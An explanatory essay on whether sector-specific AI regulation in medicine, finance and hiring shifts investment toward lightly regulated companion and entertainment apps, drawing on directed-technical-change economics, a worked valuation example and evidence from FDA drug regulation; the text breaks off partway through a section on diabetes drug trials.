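# How uneven regulation across sectors affects which AI products get built

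## The claim, and how AI rules differ between medicine, finance, hiring and consumer apps

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) regulates particular uses of the technology, some far more heavily than others. A company normally has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell software that reads X-rays, but it can usually release a chatbot for entertainment or friendship as soon as the chatbot works. If the chatbot then hurts someone, the company answers to courts and consumer-protection agencies. Both products may run on the same model, and both need the same scarce engineers.

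Critics of uneven regulation claim that it changes which AI products get built. They argue that strict rules in medicine, finance and hiring raise development costs and delay the first revenue. Founders and investors anticipate this, so money and talent shift toward entertainment and AI companions (chatbots built for a continuing personal relationship with the user). The claim requires redirection, meaning that investment leaves the strictly regulated uses and moves to lightly regulated ones. If the money leaves AI altogether, the result is shrinkage, with fewer diagnostic tools but no additional companion apps.

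### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

The best-known version of the claim dates from 2015, before today's chatbots, when Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, told the economist Tyler Cowen that innovation had been quick in computing and slow in energy, transport and medicine. Thiel's first explanation was that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". The Conversations with Tyler transcript *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company* records him comparing a software company that costs perhaps $100,000 to start with a new drug that costs around a billion dollars to bring through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Thiel then imagines the FDA regulating video games and requiring a double-blind study to show that a game is neither addictive nor damaging to the brain. That hypothetical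 comes closest to the present claim, because no one has to test a companion app in this way.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in March 2023 that AI "is simply already illegal across most of the economy" (Mollman, 2023). He was trying to calm fears about jobs, arguing that AI can't cause mass unemployment in health care, education and housing if rules keep technology out of those sectors. "Illegal" greatly overstates the legal restrictions, as the comparison below shows. Andreessen's argument also complicates the claim about companions. He argues that prices in the regulated sectors keep rising and that those sectors take a growing share of the economy, which would also increase the reward for getting an AI product into them. For a developer, hospitals would then be harder to enter than entertainment but offer a larger reward.

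An essay on a University of Washington faculty site, *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), disputes the stagnation thesis but grants that regulatory inertia and litigation risk have held back certain kinds of innovation. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the slowdown regulation explains. In the same conversation, Thiel himself calls the slowdown "overdetermined" and offers a further cause, that success in software draws more people into software while a record of failure elsewhere puts them off. If that is the main cause, loosening medical rules would draw few engineers into medicine. Andreessen's price pattern also has a rival explanation. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that services which depend on human labour become steadily more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere, regardless of regulation.

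### Before the sale or after the harm

An ex ante rule is a requirement a seller must meet before putting a product on the market, such as approval, an audit or a conformity assessment (a documented check against the legal requirements). Ex post liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens, imposed through lawsuits or enforcement. The two overlap a little, because the prospect of liability also gives companies a reason to take care in advance.

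Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, explain when prevention or liability is the better approach. Prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a court to help. But it requires regulators to predict harms, which is hard for a technology with so many applications, and the resulting rules may be too broad. The two approaches also place costs on different people. Under prevention, developers pay for compliance at the start and typically pass the cost on to customers. Under liability, victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation, which may be slow and uncertain, and people with small individual losses often have no reason to sue. For developers, liability costs come later and may never come at all.

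The rules that apply to a product often depend on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker states for it. US law treats software as a medical device when the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A model sold as a melanoma detector is therefore a device, though the same model ordinarily isn't one when it answers a question about a rash as a general chatbot. European law uses the same idea, called "intended purpose". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, specifies that the provider determines this purpose. Under one of its recitals, an AI component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and a component meant solely for convenience or better performance has none.

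This gives makers some choice over the rules they face, and US exemptions for wellness and decision-support software give them more. General-purpose models have no obvious place under these rules because they have many uses and no single stated purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this makes such models poor targets for regulation, and that rules should attach to uses and their effects.

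### The four sectors in the United States

| Sector | What triggers the rule | What must happen before sale or use | Who enforces | What happens after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The maker intends the software to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | FDA clearance or approval for most devices of moderate or high risk | FDA | Injury reports, recalls, lawsuits (with limits for fully approved devices) |
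| Finance | A lender uses the model in a credit decision, or a bank relies on it in its business | No licence for the model; supervisors expect banks to validate it | Federal financial regulators | Damages and enforcement orders for discrimination |
| Hiring | An employer uses the tool to screen or score people | New York City: independent bias audit and notice. Illinois: notice. Colorado, from January 2027: documentation and notice | City and state agencies; Colorado's attorney general | Discrimination claims and penalties; in Colorado, also an explanation to the person rejected |
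| Consumer apps | A company offers the product to the public | No general approval or audit | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Investigations, orders, private lawsuits |

Of these sectors, only medicine requires a public authority to authorize a product before its first sale. Most AI medical devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical evidence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many injury suits under state law, a protection that 510(k) clearance does not generally give. Companion apps don't need authorization before sale and don't have this protection from lawsuits.

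In finance, the law regulates the decision rather than the software used to make it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other traits, and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender therefore has trouble using a model if it cannot extract those reasons from it, even though no agency has to approve the model. Banks face additional rules that follow the pattern of 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A bank should keep an inventory of its models, have people independent of the builders validate them, and monitor them in use. Bank examiners look at how this is done, so banks ask the startups that sell to them a long list of questions.

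Hiring rules, too, apply mostly to AI developers' customers. New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and bars them from using it in ways that discriminate, but does not require an audit.

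Colorado passed a law in 2024 that went further than either, but replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. The original act covered "high-risk" systems in employment, lending, health care and several other fields. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the new statute drops the mandatory risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that the earlier version "was pretty aggressive". The new statute still requires developers to document their systems for the businesses that deploy them, and those businesses must tell people that they use automated tools and explain adverse outcomes. It is due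 to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's trigger differs from intended use, and a vendor cannot avoid it just by describing its product as an assistant. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the law applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final choice. California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only where the tool substantially replaces human decision-making, so a reviewer with real authority and understanding takes the system out of scope. Colorado's attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that, under these rules, an AI score that a recruiter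 has reviewed before or during the decision counts as influential unless the employer can show otherwise.

It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce its law. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation. The attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement isn't binding and gives companies nothing to plan around. The Chamber is a business lobby and wanted a year's delay, but its complaint is fair as it applies to investment, because a firm deciding in 2026 whether to build a hiring tool has to guess how the law will be enforced in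 2027 and after.

The Federal Trade Commission Act covers consumer apps and forbids unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every line of business. The Commission can investigate and obtain orders, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of that broad ban. Some apps also face more specific rules, such as the federal law on children's online privacy and the rules that several US states and China have written for AI companions. But for an ordinary entertainment chatbot aimed at American adults, the legal costs come mainly after release.

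### The European Union's four tiers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a single law that sorts uses of AI by risk and sets different duties for each risk level. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* gives the examples in the table below. The dates reflect the July 2026 amendment.

| Tier | Examples | Duties | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudifier" apps | Outright ban | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the nudifier ban |
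| High risk | Recruitment, lending, diagnosis | Risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those under product-safety law |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, generated content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | 2 August 2026, with four extra months for marking by systems already on sale |
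| Minimal risk | Video games, spam filters | None under the act | Not applicable |

The high-risk duties for hiring and credit were originally due in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and they feared this would make compliance far more expensive. The date for medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment left the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

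Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been deferred, in December 2026 the act requires slightly more of a companion chatbot, which must disclose that it is a machine, than of an ordinary tool that ranks job applications. The chatbot is still easier to launch, because older law on medical devices, data protection and discrimination applies to the regulated sectors. The high-risk duties can have already driven European developers out of hiring software only if developers are reacting to duties they expect, which they may well be. The deferral also gives developers a reason to launch sooner, because a system lawfully on the market before the duties take effect generally stays outside them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

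Among stand-alone high-risk uses, the amendment identifies only biometric systems as candidates for assessment by an external body. Makers of hiring and credit tools check their own conformity, which costs money but doesn't require waiting for a regulator's approval. One estimate prepared for the European Commission in 2021 put the first-year cost for a firm of 50 people at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups. Of the 559 that could be placed, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% faced transparency duties and 48.3% fell in the lowest tier. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the institute counted each startup by its riskiest use, but they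 suggest that the strict tier reaches a sizeable minority of young firms.

### Why the rules are uneven

Much of the difference between sectors comes from laws that predate AI. Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964 and credit discrimination in 1974, and it created the modern medical device regime in 1976. When AI arrived in these sectors, they already had agencies with staff, case law and inspection powers. Wang and colleagues note that regulators were applying sector frameworks to AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. No comparable agency existed for companionship or entertainment, so AI companions fell under general consumer law.

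The other reason is a judgement about harm, which is sensible as far as it goes. A film recommender can be wrong half the time and only bore its users, while a diagnostic tool that errs once in a thousand scans may cause a death. The case for checking a product in advance depends on the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it does, so it is much stronger for the diagnostic tool. *Risk levels*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, follows this reasoning when it groups computer games and customer-service chatbots with spam filters.

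An AI product's harm is harder to regulate when it builds up over months of use. An AI companion that deepens a lonely person's isolation may never produce a single output that an inspector could mark as wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein list the obstacles to regulating psychological harm from AI: addiction can look like ordinary engagement, the platforms control the behavioural data, and causation is difficult to prove. These obstacles hamper both regulators who want to write a test in advance and plaintiffs who sue afterwards.

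## How a rule changes a developer's choice between two products

The claim that strict rules push developers toward companion apps is a case of what economists call induced innovation, the idea that prices, demand and rules affect which inventions people pursue as well as how many. The British economist John Hicks introduced it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to explain why so many inventions saved labour and so few saved capital. He argued that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for several centuries, which made labour relatively expensive and gave inventors a reason to look for ways to use less of it. Hicks called inventions that respond to relative prices "induced" and the rest "autonomous", and he saw no reason why autonomous inventions should save labour more often than capital, or vice versa.

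### From wages to profits

Economists in the 1960s tried to model how firms choose which technologies to develop, but struggled to specify what an inventing firm was trying to achieve. Daron Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) explains why. The models assumed that firms picked whichever technology would cut their costs fastest at the time, because the equations had no stable solution under the more natural assumption that firms maximise profit over time. When a firm can expand its inputs and improve its technology together, output grows more than proportionally. By about 1990, growth theorists had got around this problem by separating inventors from producers. In their models, inventors have monopolies on their technologies and sell them to competing firms, so each inventor can choose what to develop according to profit.

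Models of this kind are called models of directed technical change. The best-known version, *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), distinguishes two forces. The market-size effect draws inventors to technologies that many people will use, since the cost of inventing is the same however many copies they sell. The price effect draws them to whatever is scarce, since scarce things sell for more. The two effects can conflict, because when a product becomes scarcer, its market shrinks while its price rises.

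Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, review this literature and write the reward for research in one sector, A, relative to another, B, as a product of four ratios:

reward in A ÷ reward in B = (research productivity, A/B) × (price, A/B)^(1/β) × (market size, A/B) × (existing technology, A/B)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, so the reward rises more than proportionally with the price. The main application is energy, where a carbon tax lowers the price that producers of dirty energy receive and so moves research toward clean energy. A rule on AI products can lower several of the ratios at once. Compliance spending reduces what the developer keeps from each sale, and a ban on certain uses shrinks the market. A regulator that rejects four products in ten makes research less productive, because the same effort yields fewer products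 the developer can sell.

Whether researchers leave the regulated sector depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one thing replaces another when relative prices change. In the model in Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023), lower research productivity in one sector always leaves it with less technology relative to the other, but it drives scientists out only if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, the shortage raises the sector's price so much that a larger share of scientists works there than before, though they still produce less.

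A companion chatbot is a poor substitute for a melanoma diagnosis, so on this model strict medical rules might not send any researchers into companion apps. But that conclusion assumes prices rise freely when a product is scarce, and insurers and governments largely set what hospitals receive for using a diagnostic tool. Scarcity therefore probably draws researchers back to medicine less strongly than the equations imply. Mental health is a harder case, because some people use a companion in place of a therapist.

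The last ratio, existing technology, allows a temporary rule to have lasting effects. Hémous and Olsen show that when two kinds of energy are good substitutes, research tends to go to whichever is already ahead, so a temporary tax or subsidy can change the long-run outcome. Similarly, a few years of strict rules in medicine could give consumer AI a lead that outlasts the rules. This effect is weaker when knowledge spreads between sectors, as it easily does in AI, where a better general-purpose model improves both the diagnostic tool and the companion.

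### What each product is worth

These models describe whole economies. A developer with one team and two ideas has a narrower decision to make, and can start by estimating what each product is worth today:

value = p × (discounted margins after approval) − development cost − approval cost

The chance of approval is p. A margin is a year's sales revenue minus running costs, and discounting gives less weight to money that arrives later. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a dollar received in one year is worth 87 cents today, and a dollar received in five years is worth 50 cents.

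The essay *Regulation and Innovation* describes a 1981 framework by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who listed four ways rules hold back commercial innovation: technical constraints, compliance spending, uncertainty about whether a product will pass, and delay. In the formula, compliance spending is the approval cost, uncertainty about passing is p, and delay removes the earliest years of margins. A technical constraint lowers the margins themselves, for example if a lender has to use a less accurate model so that it can give reasons for refusing a loan.

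Suppose a medical tool and a companion app each cost $20 million to develop and become obsolete after five years. The medical tool earns a margin of $30 million a year and the companion app $20 million. These figures are invented to compare the burdens. Without any rules, the medical tool is worth $80.6 million and the companion app $47.0 million, so the developer builds the medical tool. Now suppose the medical tool needs an approval that takes two years, costs $10 million whatever the outcome, and succeeds 60% of the time.

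| Product and burden | Calculation ($ million) | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tool, no rules | 100.57 − 20 | 80.6 |
| Medical tool, approval cost only | 100.57 − 20 − 10 | 70.6 |
| Medical tool, approval risk only | 0.6 × 100.57 − 20 | 40.3 |
| Medical tool, delay only | 51.79 − 20 | 31.8 |
| Medical tool, all three | 0.6 × 51.79 − 20 − 10 | 1.1 |
| Companion app | 67.04 − 20 | 47.0 |

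The approval cost is the easiest burden for companies to quantify, but it has the least effect. On its own, it would have to exceed $33 million before the developer preferred the companion, whereas delay or risk alone is enough to reverse the choice. A two-year wait removes nearly half the value of the tool's sales because it takes away two of the tool's five years on the market, and sales in those years are discounted least.

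This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the tool becomes obsolete on a fixed date. If it instead had five years of sales from the day of approval, delay alone would leave it worth $56.0 million, still more than the companion. A fixed date seems more realistic for software built on fast-improving AI models. Economists have found that long waits discourage research even in cancer-drug trials, where products become obsolete more slowly.

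The burdens also overlap. Separately, they would reduce the tool's value by $48.8 million, $40.2 million and $10.0 million, a total of $99.0 million, but together they reduce it by $79.5 million, because the developer cannot lose the same sale to both delay and rejection. As a result, removing the delay alone raises the tool's value from $1.1 million to only $30.3 million, and making approval certain while keeping the delay raises it to only $21.8 million. Neither change restores the tool's lead, which would take more than $47.0 million.

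With all three burdens in place, the medical tool overtakes the companion only if its margin exceeds about $74 million a year, roughly two and a half times the original $30 million. That could happen if approval opened up a new market, for example because health insurers paid only for approved tools or hospitals refused to buy anything else. But then the original figure may be too high, since a medical tool that no authority had checked might never have earned that much.

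The example also assumes that the medical tool was worth more before any rules applied. If the companion earned $35 million a year, it would be worth $97.3 million, the developer would choose it even without any rules, and a medical approval system would not change the choice. There are reasons to expect this in some cases. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu shows that too much research goes to products with high markups and to products that harm people other than the buyer and seller. He also compares antibiotics with dietary supplements, which have little evidence of benefit. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on supplements. Supplements need no approval before sale in the United States, but they are also cheap to invent and easy to sell to healthy people, and the spending figures don't show how much each of these causes matters.

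Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus model a similar effect that comes from competition rather than regulation. According to their abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, competing firms race toward easy projects and neglect harder ones whose value they could not fully capture. If companion apps are easier to build than diagnostic tools, competition accounts for some of the apparent effect of regulation.

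### Where the lost investment goes

At $1.1 million, the medical tool is still worth building, and the companion app is worth $47.0 million with or without the medical rule. A developer with enough money and engineers would build both. The rule therefore increases the number of companion apps only if both products need something scarce, such as money or engineers, that dropping the medical tool would free up for the companion.

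The diversion ratio is the share of investment lost by the regulated use that moves to the lightly regulated one. Suppose new rules stop 40 medical AI projects and, as a result, investors fund 10 extra companion apps of the same size. The diversion ratio is 10 divided by 40, or 25%. Ten of the 40 stopped projects count as redirection, and the other 30 count as shrinkage if their money and talent leave AI.

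The difficult part is showing that the rules caused the investment in companion apps. If investors would have funded the 10 apps anyway, the ratio is zero, even if the apps launched soon after the new rules. Counting projects instead of dollars can also mislead. If each medical project cost $20 million and each companion app $5 million, then $50 million of a lost $800 million went to companion apps, and the ratio is about 6%. Some of the investment may also move to an AI use that is neither medical nor social, such as software for programmers. That is also redirection, but it doesn't support the claim about companions.

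The standard models assume a diversion ratio rather than estimate it. Acemoglu's has a fixed number of scientists, so anyone who leaves one sector must join the other, a diversion ratio of 100%. Hémous and Olsen make the same assumption in their energy model and note that it is "not an innocuous assumption". In climate economics, William Nordhaus assumed in 2002 that new energy research fully displaces other research, while Paolo Buonanno and colleagues assumed in 2003 that it displaces none and found a much stronger benefit from policies that encourage energy research.

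Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, tried to measure the displacement by asking what companies do less of when they do more energy research. Across industries, they found no sign that a rise in energy research took resources from sectors that did little of it. But among 31 listed firms that worked on alternative energy, each additional alternative-energy patent came with about one fewer patent of other kinds at the same firm, a ratio near 100%. Among 13 firms in the car industry, they found no significant effect.

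The one-for-one estimate is fragile. It was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and Popp and Newell warn that their instruments, the outside variables that help separate cause from coincidence, were weak. The car sample was even smaller. But Popp and Newell's explanation for the contrast is plausible. The alternative-energy firms filed more patents when their sales rose, which suggests that they had good ideas they couldn't afford to pursue. The car companies were larger and showed no sign of being short of money, so they could add one line of research without cutting another.

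The study also left out firms that did almost nothing except energy research. In a column also titled *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp explains that displacement inside the firm is not an issue for a company that specialises in one energy technology. There were many such small companies. Of the 3,059 organisations with alternative-energy patents, 1,935 had only one.

The diversion ratio should be high where the same resources can serve either product. A company with its own general-purpose model can assign the same engineers to a symptom checker or an AI companion. A generalist venture fund has already raised its money and has to invest it within a few years, so a dollar it withholds from a diagnostic startup will go to another startup, quite possibly a consumer one. Experienced engineers are scarce, so those who leave a cancelled medical project will soon find other work in AI.

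The ratio should be low among specialists. A radiologist whose company relies on hospital contacts and labelled scans has little to offer an entertainment business. A health-care fund has usually promised its backers to invest in health care, and if medical AI looks unattractive, it can invest in drugs or clinics instead. In these cases, a strict rule mostly produces shrinkage, at least at first. The ratio may rise later, because the fund's backers can put their next commitment elsewhere and graduates can choose a different field.

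Even a high ratio may have little visible effect on the receiving market. Ten extra companion apps would be a large change in a market of 50 but hardly noticeable in a market of 1,000. Medicine would lose 40 projects in either case.

### Waiting for the rule

The example assumes that the developer knows the rule. Often the rule is still under discussion, which gives developers a reason to wait even when a product looks profitable on average. They can't recover what they spend on development if the rule turns out to be unfavorable, so they may prefer to see the rule before deciding whether to spend it.

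Suppose the same medical tool needs no approval yet, but lawmakers will decide shortly before its launch whether to impose a rule so strict that nobody could sell it. Waiting for the decision before building the tool would delay its launch by a year. If lawmakers don't impose the rule, waiting costs the developer about $23.5 million, which is the lost first year of sales less a small saving from paying for development later. If they do impose it, waiting saves the $20 million development cost. Waiting is therefore better once the chance of the strict rule exceeds 54%. At 60%, building immediately still has a positive expected value of about $20 million, but waiting has a higher one. The team would probably work on something else during that year, such as a companion app, which it can start at once.

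Developers have reason for this kind of caution. A company that planned around the original rules would have prepared for EU high-risk duties that were then postponed, or for duties in Colorado's 2024 law that were mostly dropped when the state replaced it.

Developers may therefore invest more once a rule is settled than during a long debate over what it will be. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists predictability for long-term investment among the benefits of regulation in fast-changing sectors, but also warns that excessive rules lead firms to move their activity to places with fewer of them. In the example, certainty helps only if the tool is still worth building under the final rule.

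### When a rule prompts innovation

The main argument on the other side, known as the Porter hypothesis, comes from environmental economics. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue that well-designed standards lead companies to innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying, and sometimes save more than that cost. This conflicts with the usual assumption that a company would already have found any profitable improvement. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited attention and incomplete information. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades that companies reported to a voluntary US energy-saving programme paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before joining.

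Their examples include Raytheon, an American electronics and defence company that had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent that raised average product quality and lowered operating costs. Hicks had allowed for such cases in 1932, when he observed that a change in prices might lead inventors to methods that would have been profitable even before the change, if anyone had known of them. He thought such inventions were "perhaps not very common".

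*Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, by Lanoie and Ambec, describes three versions of the hypothesis, drawn from a 1997 paper by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer. The weak version is that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, such as cleaner processes. The narrow version is that flexible rules do this better than rules that prescribe a particular technology. The strong version is that the resulting savings exceed the cost of compliance. A regulated product would become more attractive than it was before the rule only if the strong version were true.

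Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney attacked the strong version of the Porter hypothesis as soon as it appeared. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they compared the $102 billion the United States spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion. Later research has been more favorable to Porter but has not settled the dispute. Cohen and Tubb (2018) gathered more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness and found that they varied widely in direction and statistical significance. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a later review of 58 papers, concluded that environmental rules generally increase green innovation. The OECD calls the evidence on the hypothesis as a whole inconclusive.

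These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 58-paper review counts green inventions, while Cohen and Tubb look at how companies or countries perform. A company may invent a cleaner process and still be worse off than before the rule. Its new research may also displace other work. Popp and Newell cite a survey in which most of the Austrian firms questioned had cancelled or postponed other research projects after new limits on solvents came in. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) therefore goes too far when it cites environmental rules as proof that AI regulation needn't sacrifice innovation. The evidence supports the weak version of the hypothesis fairly well, but the strong version much less.

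Something like the weak version is visible in AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that staff who work on the safety and fairness of AI cite existing and expected regulation to win budgets. This works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that safety requirements on products built with a supplier's AI model do not reduce what the companies involved invest in safety, though overly strict rules may drive the supplier out of the market. Both works concern spending on product safety, which can rise even as fewer products get built.

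For the hypothetical medical tool, an offset of the strong kind would have to raise the yearly margin from $30 million to about $74 million, or make approval much faster and more likely. Some gain is conceivable, since thorough testing may reveal errors that would have driven customers away. But Porter's examples are mostly established manufacturers that had to comply or give up a business they already had. Raytheon, for example, was not going to stop making circuit boards. A startup choosing its first product can avoid the regulated market altogether, and then it never does the compliance work that is supposed to produce the savings. A hospital-software company with long-standing customers is closer to Raytheon's position, so strict rules are more likely to change how it builds a diagnostic tool than whether it builds one.

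## Delay, cost and uncertainty of approval: evidence from drugs and devices

In the worked example, delay hurt the medical tool more than the cost of approval did. Evidence from drugs and medical devices can help show whether companies respond this way in practice, because the FDA has required approval for decades and has sometimes made it much harder for some products than for others.

### Delay: the shortage of drugs for early cancer

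A company that wants to sell a cancer drug in the United States usually has to show the FDA that patients who take it live longer. Researchers can't see a difference in survival until enough patients in the trial have died, so trials are short for cancers that kill quickly and long for cancers that people survive for years. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One took three years and enrolled men whose cancer had spread, with an expected five-year survival rate of about 20%. The other took 18 years and enrolled men with early cancer, with an expected five-year survival rate of about 80%. A private company funded the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute funded the long one.

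A long trial also shortens the time a company can sell a drug under patent. Companies usually apply for the patent when they discover a compound, and it lasts 20 years from filing, so an 18-year trial would leave two years of protected sales, not counting any extension.

Budish and colleagues matched the National Cancer Institute's registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 groups of patients, each defined by the type of cancer and, where possible, its stage. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer and just over 6,000 to patients whose cancer had not spread, while fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

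Early cancers may have fewer trials for reasons other than delay. Dying patients may want new drugs more urgently, and early cancers may offer fewer scientific openings. Blood cancers provide a test because the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint for them, a measurement that predicts survival and is available much sooner. For leukaemia, doctors can count blood cells to see whether a drug has pushed the disease into remission, so a trial need not last longer just because patients live longer. Blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials than those with worse survival. Where patients die quickly, so that a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in these cases too.

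From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the delay by one year raises research investment by 7% to 23%. The estimate probably includes the effect of lower costs as well as the shorter wait, since shorter trials are cheaper to run. It is also based on counts of trials, which vary greatly in size, and on a single family of cancers.

The harm to patients could be large. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003 survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while progress against other cancers was concentrated among the deadliest. Budish and colleagues calculate that if progress against the other cancers had kept pace, US patients diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. They value those years at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7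 billion to $172 billion, and call the estimate "rough at best". Regulators could not prevent all of this loss by accepting surrogate endpoints, because many cancers have no surrogate that doctors trust. For instance, a drug that lowers a prostate cancer patient's level of prostate-specific antigen may not lengthen his life.

These results show that delay changes which drugs companies develop, but not where the missing research went. The gap in research between early and late cancer would look the same whether companies moved money from one to the other or never spent it. Public funding gives a partial clue. Each ten-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones, so private companies avoided long projects more than public funders did. One guess is that some of the private money went to drugs for late-stage cancer, which need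 similar chemists and the same hospitals.

### Cost: the 1962 drug amendments

Until 1962, US law required drug makers to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress then also required them to prove that it worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the new requirement harmed patients more than it helped them. The average number of drugs with a new active compound reaching the US market fell from 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970. Peltzman used expert evaluations of the drugs to weigh the benefits lost on effective drugs against the money saved on useless ones, and estimated that the net harm was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

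A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the amendments from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. New combinations of existing drugs, for example, had already fallen from 352 a year in the late 1950s to 239 a year in the period ending in 1962. Critics also argued that chemists had used up the easy discoveries of the post-war years. Later researchers therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the American rules. The productivity of drug research fell in Britain too, but by less, which suggests that the amendments caused only part of the American decline.

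These studies had little effect on policy at the time. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site says the policy community's response was "exceedingly chilly", and notes that the dispute was partly about values that were hard to quantify. Patients harmed by a bad drug are much easier to identify than patients who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed.

The drop in new drugs is weak evidence that companies redirected investment to less regulated products. The count falls if companies leave the industry, but it also falls if they spend as much as before and each drug costs more. Development certainly did become more expensive. By the early 1970s, one estimate put the development of a new drug at more than $10 million and eight to ten years, and less than a tenth of the drugs that had entered human testing since 1962 had reached the market. None of this indicates that the money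 went to less regulated products.

Lower approval costs can also discourage innovation. *Peltzman Revisited* looks at generic drugs, the cheap copies that other companies sell once a patent has expired. After Congress renewed the fee programme for generics in 2017 and barriers to making them fell, more companies entered and prices dropped. In the paper's model, this discourages innovation because strict rules on generics had protected the companies that invent new drugs, but consumers gain more from the competition than they lose.

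### Cost: heart trials for diabetes drugs

In 2007, an analysis of earlier trials raised concerns that Avandia, a widely used diabetes drug, increased the risk of heart attack. The FDA responded in December 2008 by asking makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to rule out an increase in cardiovascular risk of more than 80% before approval, and a smaller increase afterwards. The request applied even to drugs whose early tests had given no cause for concern, according to a later FDA briefing. European regulators soon adopted the same approach, according to the review *Clinical implications of cardiovascular outcome trials in type 2 diabetes*, so a company could not easily avoid the trials by selling in Europe first.

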